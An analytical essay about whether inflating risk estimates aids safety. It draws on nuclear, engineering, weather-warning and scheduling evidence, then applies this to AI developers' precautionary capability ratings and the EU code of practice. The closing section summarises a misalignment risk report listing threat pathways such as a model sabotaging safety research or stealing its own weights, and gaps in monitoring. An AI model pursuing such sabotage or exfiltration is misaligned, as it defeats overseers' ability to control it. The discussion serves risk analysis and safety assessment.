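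Raju disputes the much lower figures that reactor vendors quote, from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million a year. At 1 in 10 million, we would expect 0.0015 accidents in the worldwide record, so six or eight would be practically impossible. Raju reaches the same conclusion when he allows safety to improve exponentially or to vary between regions. This rules out the idea that past reactors were that safe, but the vendors' figures are for newer designs, which the accidents at older plants can't test directly.

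His better argument against the new figures is that one cause can disable several backups at once, as with the two pumps. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

Leaving out causes can also make a total too low, even when the individual inputs are sound. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the accident at Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate instruments, a problem the Reactor Safety Study hadn't considered. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that analysts didn't model at the time. The NRC adds that a French study around 1990 found that the risk while a reactor is shut down could be comparable to the risk at full power. An analyst who considered only full power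 could have missed about half the total risk.

### Estimates that ran high

Some parts of the same nuclear analyses were too pessimistic. Experts had estimated how often accidents would start, for example with a loss of cooling, and the NRC reports that their estimates were higher than later statistics. Estimates of component failure rates generally agreed with experience because analysts had taken them from operating records. Multiplying every input by four would have made both sets of estimates less accurate and would not have added any of the causes the analyses had missed.

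Analysts can also leave estimates high on purpose. According to the NRC, they often start with conservative assumptions and refine only the scenarios that look important, so their estimates for minor scenarios stay too high.

In civil engineering, the evidence suggests that calculated failure probabilities are either too high or roughly right. The engineer Dirk Proske compared them with recorded collapses of bridges, dams, tunnels and buildings, and found that structures usually collapse less often than calculated. *Comparison of tunnel failure frequencies and failure probabilities* instead reports that calculated and observed values agree very well for bridges, dams and nuclear plants, because the factors missing from the calculations nearly cancel out. Collapse records omit weak bridges that their owners closed in time, so a low collapse rate partly reflects good inspection.

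A single measurement can expose an overestimate. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes a plant that installed an interlock to keep workers out of an area while radioactive fuel was on a ramp there. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger it or endanger anyone.

The Forum's guide also describes an error in the other direction, in which an author who knew of two fires in ten years entered a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Two fires in ten years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 41 to 1 in 1.4 a year, and even the lowest of these is 240 times his figure. To reduce the average rate of 1 in 5 to his figure, the new precautions would have had to prevent 99.95% of fires. If they prevented 90%, the rate would be 1 in 50. The Forum also notes that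 the precautions might not address fires that start in ways that hadn't yet occurred.

Multiplying every estimate by a standard factor of ten would have left this one 200 times below the recorded rate and made the radiation on the ramp look even more dangerous.

### When analysts disagree with each other

Pasman and Rogers warn in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that separate analysts' estimates for the same system can differ by orders of magnitude, because the analysts choose different assumptions, scenarios and data. For example, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail on a mission, including one of 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent engineer. The table shows how multiplying every estimate by ten would change its error if the true figure were 1 in 1,000. It uses the lower end of the independent engineer's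 range, 1 in 100.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Error before | Error after multiplying by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer | 1 in 100 | 10 times too high | 100 times too high |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 3 times too high | 33 times too high |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too low | None |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too low | 10 times too low |

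Multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the highest a thousand times the lowest. A smaller multiplier of about 2.3 would balance the overestimates and underestimates on a logarithmic scale, but individual estimates would still range from 23 times too high to 43 times too low. As with the students' deadlines, a multiplier can correct an average bias without reducing the scatter.

NASA never lost a Shuttle to a main engine failure, but that record couldn't settle the argument about the engines. Even if the chance of such a loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had a 26% chance of completing 135 flights without one.

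To reduce scatter, someone has to find out why the analysts disagree. Pasman and Rogers think the most serious problems are in identifying hazards, defining scenarios and finding failure data, and that companies hesitate to share data because they fear publicity and lawsuits. Averaging several estimates can also help if the analysts make different mistakes, and it keeps the result from depending on which analyst the client hired. The mean of the four engine estimates is about 1 in 300, although it depends almost entirely on the two highest.

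### Three failures where half a failure was expected

Suppose a company's assessments predicted 0.5 failures across all its plants and 3 occurred, which is 6 times the prediction. If failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true expected number of failures is about 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing by 0.5 gives an interval of roughly 1.2 to 18 for the ratio of actual to predicted failures.

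The analyst can be fairly confident that the estimates were too low, but she has little idea by how much. If she multiplies the next estimate by 6 and the right factor is 1.2, the result is five times too high. If the right factor is 18, it is three times too low.

As with the pump's failure data, she can combine the company's record with evidence from similar companies. Suppose those companies' estimates have been about right on average, and she gives that evidence the same weight as 2 failures where 2 were predicted. The total is then 5 failures against 2.5 predicted, so she would double the next estimate. Some early analysts of fires at nuclear plants used limited experimental data to set a factor for errors in their fire models, but the NRC notes that recent analysts have not done this.

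The prediction is also uncertain. Martz and Picard (1998), in *On comparing PRA results with operating experience*, propose calculating how likely the observed failures would be if the assessment were right. With exactly 0.5 failures expected, the chance of three or more is 1.4%. If 0.5 is instead the mean of a gamma distribution (a common choice for failure rates) with a 95th percentile of 1.9, the chance rises to about 5%, which weakens the case that the assessments were too low.

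Near misses provide more data than accidents, since a plant with no accidents may still have had dozens of small leaks or failed backup systems. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses near misses, or precursors, to estimate how often core damage occurs. But an analyst has to estimate how likely each near miss was to become an accident, and a model that leaves out a cause can distort that estimate too.

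### The accidents people remember

The interval of 1.2 to 18 is valid only if nobody chose the company because of its failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an assessment that predicts 0.5 failures, and the assessments are perfectly calibrated. About 607 companies will have no failures. The other 393 will have about 500 between them, or 1.27 each. A researcher who studies only the companies with failures will conclude that the estimates were 2.5 times too low. If the assessments had predicted 0.1 failures each, the same mistake would make them look more than ten times too low.

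Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, so selection could account for part of the gaps they found. But it can't explain the gap between the Shuttle managers' estimate and experience. Even if a thousand programmes had each made 135 flights with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance that any of them would lose two vehicles would be about 1 in 1,100.

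Records can also miss accidents, which makes estimates look better than they were. Raju found that the International Atomic Energy Agency kept no comprehensive list of core-damage accidents, so he relied on other people's compilations. A fair test would start from a complete list of predictions made before anyone knew the outcomes, and would count the plants that had no accidents as well as those that did.

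## How decision-makers respond to inflated estimates

A plant manager rarely has a full record of how earlier predictions turned out, so she has to decide how far to trust an estimate without that evidence. If she suspects that analysts exaggerate, she may discount their figures; otherwise, she will act on figures that are too high. An analyst who inflates an estimate to protect people is therefore relying on the manager to react in a particular way.

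### The discounting dilemma

Suppose again that the evidence supports a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for a pump, but the analyst reports 1 in 100 as her best estimate. The manager will buy a second pump if she thinks the probability is above 1 in 500, so her decision depends on how much she thinks the analyst has inflated the estimate.

| How far the manager thinks the analyst raised it | Failure probability she believes | Does she buy the second pump? |
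|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| 3 times | 1 in 300 | Yes |
| 10 times (correct) | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| 30 times | 1 in 3,000 | No |

A manager who correctly guesses how much the analyst inflated the estimate makes the same decision as she would have with the best estimate, so the inflation protects nobody. It leads her to buy a second pump only if she guesses wrong. Two managers who agree about the price of a pump and the harm from a failure can still disagree about whether to buy one, just because they made different guesses about the inflation.

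Discounting also weakens honest warnings. Suppose a manager thinks any figure she receives is equally likely to be honest or ten times too high. An honest analyst tells her that a pump fails 1 time in 300, often enough to justify a second pump. The manager averages 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000, gets about 1 in 550, and doesn't buy the second pump. The analyst would have to exaggerate to get the right decision, which would give managers more reason to discount the next figure.

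Readers often know that a figure is high without knowing by how much. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, most policy makers in the 1980s knew that cancer risk estimates were upper bounds, but far fewer realised how much the cautious steps together raised them. Even specialists disagreed about the size of the overestimate. Two analysts at the EPA thought the agency's estimate of the cancer risk from benzene was four times too high, while a physician working for industry thought it was ten times too high, though they all used the same basic model and data.

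### Rain forecasts

Daily weather forecasts are a good test of whether readers could learn how much to discount inflated estimates, because anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked the channel's forecasts at 42 US locations over 14 months. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

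On average, the same-day forecasts gave a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time, so they were 5.2 percentage points too high. For forecasts made up to nine days ahead, the average error ranged from 1.5 points too low to 5.2 points too high, depending on how far ahead they were. From April to September, the same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high.

Someone who believed the 20% forecasts could have wasted money. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor event can cover the stage for £100, and would lose £1,000 if rain fell on it uncovered. She should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. On 100 days with a 20% forecast, covering the stage would cost £10,000, while leaving it uncovered would cost about £5,500.

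Discounting every forecast equally would not have corrected the exaggeration. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so Bickel and Kim advise using them as they are. Dividing every forecast by 3.6 would correct the 20% forecasts but turn a reliable 70% into 19%. Dividing by 1.3, the average exaggeration, would turn 70% into 54% and still leave the 20% forecasts nearly three times too high.

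The bias in The Weather Channel's forecasts may not have been deliberate. Forecasters chose a description such as "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probabilities to fit. Bickel and Kim suspect that this program treated all chances below 30% as nearly the same. The eight-day forecasts, which people rarely edited, were also 5.2 percentage points too high on average, so human caution can't explain all of the bias.

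The Weather Channel rarely forecast a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would take this to mean the forecasters didn't know. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, point out that 50% would have been a strong forecast, since it was more than twice the usual frequency of rain. In the earlier data, the channel gave a 60% chance in nearly a quarter of its eight-day forecasts and a 50% chance in fewer than 1 in 100. Avoiding 50% made the forecasts less accurate, and neither paper tests whether it prevented any misunderstanding.

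Readers can also keep discounting forecasts that are no longer inflated. For their second study, Bickel and colleagues collected nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warmer months were 0.6 percentage points too high on average, compared with 6.4 in the first study, although the second study covered many more places. After a next-day forecast of 70% in those months, it rained 84% of the time. Someone who still discounted that forecast would have underestimated the chance of rain even more.

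Bickel and colleagues think that most people probably take rain forecasts at face value, and that few would know how to correct them. This is an informed guess, because they studied the forecasts rather than the people using them.

### Tornado warnings and the cry wolf effect

People who can't work out how much to discount an inflated estimate may still stop responding after too many false alarms, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the country using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

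They also found that false alarms and longer warning times had effects on casualties of about equal size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. If so, issuing more warnings to be safe would not have made people safer overall.

This evidence is about casualties, so the reason for the difference is less certain. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis didn't capture. To find out how people respond, researchers have to ask them or run experiments.

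Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with the record of warnings in their counties. Respondents overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. The actual rate also didn't predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

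Several features of the survey could have made an effect hard to detect. In the average participant's county, almost 90% of warnings over five years had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. So little variation would make it hard to see a difference in behaviour. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of what they did.

The other studies that Lim and colleagues review have mixed results. In a survey of 804 people, Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted protective action, but not how common people thought false alarms were. Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future warnings. Lindell and colleagues found a link between experiencing false alarms and intending to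 take shelter immediately, but it was weak enough to be due to chance.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the rate of false alarms in an experiment. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. InsuranceNewsNet's report on the research, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, describes a moderate cry wolf effect among 354 participants. But Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against the effect, because reducing false alarms didn't significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be right if only large changes in the number of false alarms affect compliance.

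These results don't show that inflated estimates are worse than cautious decisions, because both can cause false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster issued a warning each time the chance of a tornado was 25%, three warnings in four would be false alarms. A manager who buys backup pumps even when they are very unlikely to be needed will rarely use one, even if her estimates are accurate. But the forecaster can tell people in advance how many false alarms to expect, while an analyst who inflates the probability can't do this without revealing the inflation. Telling people may help, since participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment responded better to warnings that included a probability.

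### When a rule uses the inflated figure

A manager can't discount an estimate if a rule requires her to compare it with a fixed limit. At hazardous waste sites in the US Superfund programme, the EPA generally requires a clean-up if the estimated lifetime cancer risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. Officials have discretion when the risk is between that level and 1 in a million. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, recalculated the risks at 141 sites using mean values in place of the EPA's conservative ones, which had given risks 27 times as high. With mean values, over 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the discretionary range.

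For example, if the mean values give a risk of 1 in 100,000, multiplying by 27 gives about 1 in 3,700. The official would have discretion with the lower figure but not with the higher one. At more than half of the sites that required a clean-up, though, the risk calculated from mean values was also high enough to require one.

Whether the EPA was too strict at the other sites depends on how it chose the limit. If the people who set the limit of 1 in 10,000 expected it to apply to conservative estimates, they may have allowed for some exaggeration. Switching to mean values without changing the limit would then relax the standard. But dividing the limit by 27 wouldn't exactly preserve the old standard, because that figure summarises many sites and the exaggeration would vary between them.

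A better risk estimate also doesn't settle whether a clean-up is worth the money. Hamilton and Viscusi favoured judging sites by the risk to the whole exposed population. *The Superfund Debate*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objected that this gives little weight to a serious threat to a few people living near a site. Someone who wants to protect those people can argue for a stricter limit on individual risk without raising the estimate.

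High early estimates can also affect which problems an agency works on. In the late 1970s, the EPA gave high priority to benzene emissions from plants that made maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that the EPA based this decision on early emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones.

### Hidden reserves in project schedules

People can also use up a safety allowance that they know about. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt made this claim about project schedules in his 1997 novel *Critical Chain*. In his account, people add spare time to their estimate for each task, then start late because they know they have it. Anyone who finishes early has little reason to admit it, since a manager might allow less time on the next project. The project therefore suffers from every delay but gains little from tasks that go well.

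Suppose a project has ten consecutive tasks. Each takes 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the planner allows 15 days for each. The schedule is 150 days long, including 50 days of reserve. If nobody hands over their work early, the project will still miss its deadline if any task takes more than 15 days. If task times are independent and normally distributed, about 39% of such projects will be late.

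Goldratt would remove the spare time from the tasks and put a shared reserve at the end of the project. The reserve can be much smaller than the spare time it replaces because early finishes in some tasks offset delays in others. Everyone can also see how much of it is left. In this example, if people started each task as soon as the previous one was done, the project would have a 95% chance of finishing within about 116 days.

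The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the claim that people use up spare time. That claim is hard to test with ordinary project records, because a task that took all 15 days may have needed them. Companies that adopt Goldratt's method usually also try to stop staff from switching between tasks, so a faster project doesn't show that hidden reserves caused the earlier delays. A fair field test would randomly assign similar projects to use either separate reserves or a shared one.

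People don't always use all the time available. The students in Buehler's fourth study finished their assignments an average of several days before the deadline. But nobody was waiting to start another task when they finished, so they had less reason to hide an early finish than workers in Goldratt's account.

The comparison with safety estimates is also limited. Workers may slow down because a planner has allowed 15 days, but an analyst's estimate of 1 in 100 doesn't make a pump fail more often. An inflated risk estimate can increase danger only through people's decisions, such as when engineers assume it includes enough caution to cover a new problem.

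### How much this says about a safety case

Readers can discover errors in weather forecasts more quickly than errors in safety cases. In Bickel and Kim's data, each location had about 117 same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain over the 14 months. It rained on about 6 of those days instead of the expected 23, so a careful observer could have noticed the exaggeration within a year.

A plant manager could learn almost as quickly whether a failure estimate is inflated for pumps that she uses often. Suppose an analyst estimates that each of ten pumps fails on 1 in 100 starts, and the plant starts each pump 30 times a year. If the estimate is right, the manager should expect three failures a year, and the chance of none is only about 5%. A year without a failure would give her reason to question the estimate.

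She can't do this for rare accidents. If an analyst estimates that a reactor's core will be damaged once in 10,000 years, equally strong evidence that the estimate is too high would require about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, roughly twice the worldwide operating record. A manager at a single plant could believe a tenfold exaggeration, or discount an honest estimate, for her whole career without learning that she was wrong.

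The weather studies show that people who read repeated forecasts have a chance to learn their errors, and that frequent false alarms may make people less responsive. Managers may discount one-off safety cases in the same way, but this is only an inference. They may be more suspicious than the public because they know the analysts and the analysts' incentives. They can also ask to see the assumptions, which someone listening to a tornado warning can't.

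The more direct evidence comes from cases collected by the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum. One is the interlock described earlier, which real fuel was too weak to trigger. The Forum warns that incidents like this can discredit the whole safety case process, even though the safety case's author was only trying to be cautious. Workers who had watched the door open might reasonably pay less attention to the next radiation warning, though the Forum doesn't say whether they did.

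In another case, people seem to have ignored a cautious conclusion. Engineers had not confirmed that an old building's roof would hold if the ventilation system lowered the indoor air pressure too far. But nobody limited how many people could work on the roof, which the Forum takes as a sign that nobody was really worried. The building had known air leaks, so the pressure could not have fallen very far. The staff may well have been right not to worry, but if the roof had been weak, ignoring the conclusion would have left people in danger.

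Believing a cautious figure can also do harm. At one store, planners thought a security improvement would require a robot to move radioactive packages, because they had based the plan on the package with the highest dose rate. When they looked at the whole range of packages, they found that workers could safely move them by hand, and the improvement happened much sooner. The Forum also warns that an overly cautious accident analysis can require so many extra inspections that the harm from maintenance workers' added radiation exposure outweighs the benefit of the inspections.

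The Forum's cases show how inflated estimates can do harm, but the Forum doesn't say how often such problems occur.

The Forum's warning against using one conservatism to answer several problems is closer to Goldratt's argument. If the engineers in the earlier example had recorded their tenfold margin, they would have seen it fall to about 3.3 after the first threefold problem and about 1.1 after the second, too little to cover the third. The Forum therefore recommends replacing unquantified conservatism with a larger stated margin, especially when something could use that margin up.

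## Cautious estimates in AI safety cases

AI developers seldom express the risk from a model as a number, so they usually have no numerical margin to state. The largest developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards, and test whether each new model has reached one. These tests are often inconclusive. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times made a precautionary classification, meaning that they applied the stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

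### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, though it had not determined that it had. The threshold covers models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

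Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply the stricter standard unless it determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so the burden of proof was on anyone who claimed that a model didn't need the safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" and was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

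OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it gave GPT-5 the rating. According to Fortune (2025), the extra safeguards for ChatGPT agent included a system that flags potentially unsafe requests for expert review. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

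In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, one for each skill that attackers had needed in past incidents that caused severe harm: finding exploitable flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI considers success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so the tests could not rule out that it was High.

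On the consistency benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, only slightly more than the 87% scored by GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. OpenAI also considers other evidence, but when a model's score is this close to its predecessor's, it is more defensible to treat a model that passes as possibly dangerous than to treat one that just fails as safe.

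### A lower bar for action

A precautionary classification can leave the estimate alone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Every model with the ability passes the tests, but so do 30% of models without it. If the new model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%

A developer who estimates a 45% probability that its model is above the threshold thinks the model is probably below it. But if missing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, then under Talbot Page's rule for regulating chemicals, the developer should act whenever the probability is above 5%. All the caution comes from this low cutoff, so the developer doesn't need to raise the 45% estimate to be cautious.

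Anthropic and OpenAI described their decisions in much this way, but neither gave a probability or a figure for how much worse one kind of error would be than the other. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means a 45% chance or a 1% chance. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to almost any model, since no finite set of tests can rule out an ability. Each company must be deciding how much doubt is enough, and publishing that threshold, even as a rough range, would let others judge it.

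Announcements can also omit the caveat that a rating is precautionary. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own post said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Anyone who saw only Altman's announcement would mistake the precautionary rating for a finding, and would therefore be relying on an inflated estimate.

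OpenAI makes one input to its ratings deliberately pessimistic. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals and answers limited for safety as successes, because they could otherwise make the model look less capable than it is. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or limited its answer 8.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 30% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30. OpenAI's method counts refusals as correct, so the model gets 80%. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, its true score is about 71%. Under the same assumption, a model with 50 correct answers and 8 refusals gets 58% instead of about 54%. The method is a reasonable safeguard against underestimating either model, but its margin is about 9 points for the first and 4 for the second, so the adjusted scores are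 a poor guide to which model knows more.

Precaution at one level can also draw attention away from the level above. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed its third level of safeguards, but that it had ruled out the need for the fourth. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not publicly defined the fourth level, although in 2023 it had promised to do so by the time it reached the third. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the levels now referred to sets of safeguards. A developer can decide that a model lacks an ability before designing safeguards against it, but people outside the company can check that decision only if they know which ability the developer ruled out and on what evidence.

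### Astra's four weeks

GPT-6 Astra is the only model here whose developer later confirmed its suspicion. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

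OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for developing attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might already have had access to the answers. It therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

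| Model | Date | Threshold | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Help with weapons, for people with basic scientific training | Could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it in September |

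For Astra, the precaution covered the weeks OpenAI spent gathering better evidence. The biology rating has stayed provisional for much longer. In February 2026, seven months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High. Only one of the four cases has been confirmed and the other three are unresolved, so outsiders can tell almost nothing about developers' calibration. They could begin to check it if developers attached a probability to each announcement and later reported which models had crossed the threshold.

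Keeping a provisional rating also has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts that its filters will sometimes block legitimate requests, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. These drawbacks are probably minor compared with a successful biological weapon attack, but they recur with every model, so it is worth finding out whether the threshold has been crossed.

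### A laboratory trial with novices

Cybersecurity experts can test a model by letting it attack a test system, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a biological weapon, so developers rely mostly on written questions and expert opinion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues instead ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices do hands-on laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants, whereas the few earlier studies of this kind had ten or fewer or were short. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used a model, and independent judges assessed the results.

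There was no significant difference on the main outcome, but the confidence interval was wide. Good benchmark scores might not carry over to the laboratory, partly because novices may not know how to get expert answers out of a model or how to apply them over a long task. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had similarly thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the system's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

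A result like this may not rule out a large effect. Suppose 76 people work with a model and 76 without, and 5 in each group complete the task. The best estimate is that the model makes no difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.3 to 3.3, so the model might triple a novice's chance of success or cut it by two thirds. The researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

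The invented trial gives evidence against a tenfold increase, which is a useful bound. Whether that would settle the classification depends on how large an increase the thresholds require. Anthropic's threshold refers to models that "significantly" assist people and OpenAI's to models that "meaningfully" help them, but neither definition includes a number. The trial comes close to settling the classification if only a tenfold increase counts, but leaves it open if a doubling is enough.

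A trial also measures the average effect on novices, while the danger may come from unusual ones. OpenAI's experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. Suppose 1 novice in 20 is like this, and a model raises their chance of success from 20% to 60% but does nothing for the others, who succeed 4% of the time. The average rises only from 4.8% to 6.8%, or about one and a half extra successes among 76 people. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss the threefold increase among the resourceful novices.

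Making a weapon would also involve steps that no ethical trial can include, such as obtaining and deploying a dangerous pathogen, so success on laboratory tasks is only part of what the thresholds describe. The trial's models date from mid-2025, around the time of the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the result is reasonable evidence about that generation but weak evidence about the more capable models of 2026.

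The trial should lower the best estimate of how much the 2025 models helped novices, at least for anyone who had relied on benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that the precautionary ratings were mistaken. If a developer's bar for action was a 5% chance that a model had crossed the threshold, and it cut its estimate from 30% to 15% after reading the trial, it would still be right to keep the safeguards.

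### Safety margins in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer who follows the code must do a full risk assessment before release. The developer compares each large-scale risk with tiers set in advance and works out how far its safeguards reduce the risk. It must also add a safety margin for earlier gaps in testing and the possibility that the safeguards will not work as intended.

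A developer can meet such a rule without changing its estimate. If the highest acceptable chance of a given kind of attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the margin is a factor of five, the best estimate has to be below 1 in 5,000. The limit and the margin are both visible, so a regulator who thinks a factor of five is too small can say so.

The developer could base part of the allowance on its own record. Suppose users have typically got released models to solve 50% more problems than pre-release tests had shown. Multiplying the next test score by 1.5 would correct the average error, as reference class forecasting does for building costs. The margin would then cover cases in which the tests underestimated a model by more than usual.

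The margin is harder to assess when the tiers are described in words instead of numbers. A developer who says a model is "well below" the next tier has claimed a margin without saying how large it is. Caution can also be counted twice, as it can when a plant's analyst and its manager each add some. If a developer has counted refusals as successes because its tests might understate a model's ability, the score already includes part of the allowance for weak testing. The developer should state this in the assessment before anyone adds a margin for the same weakness.

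### What "very low" rests on

Anthropic has also begun to write arguments about misalignment, the possibility that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own. In the first, about sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic called its argument a risk report because, in other industries, "safety case" often implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have.

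The team had planned three largely independent arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend any, and that people would notice and stop it if it tried. If each independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only 1 time in 1,000. But Bowman found that none of them was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't exclude rare lapses. And no leading developer had all the monitoring that the third argument needed. If the chances of error were instead 100%, 10% and 50%, all three arguments would be wrong 1 time in 20.

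The team instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or a model stealing its own weights (the numbers that define it). For each pathway, the report combines some of several dozen smaller claims into an argument that the risk is low. This makes it easier to see which facts matter. For example, a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking turned out to be important in two or three pathways. An analyst at a nuclear plant would recognise this as a common cause and would not treat the protections against those pathways as separate.

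Bowman doesn't say what probability "very low" stands for, so readers with very different figures in mind could agree with the claim. If the risk from each of the nine pathways were below 1 in 10,000, their combined risk would be below about 1 in 1,100. If each risk were 1 in 100, the combined risk could be as high as 9%. Any pathways missing from the list would add to either total.

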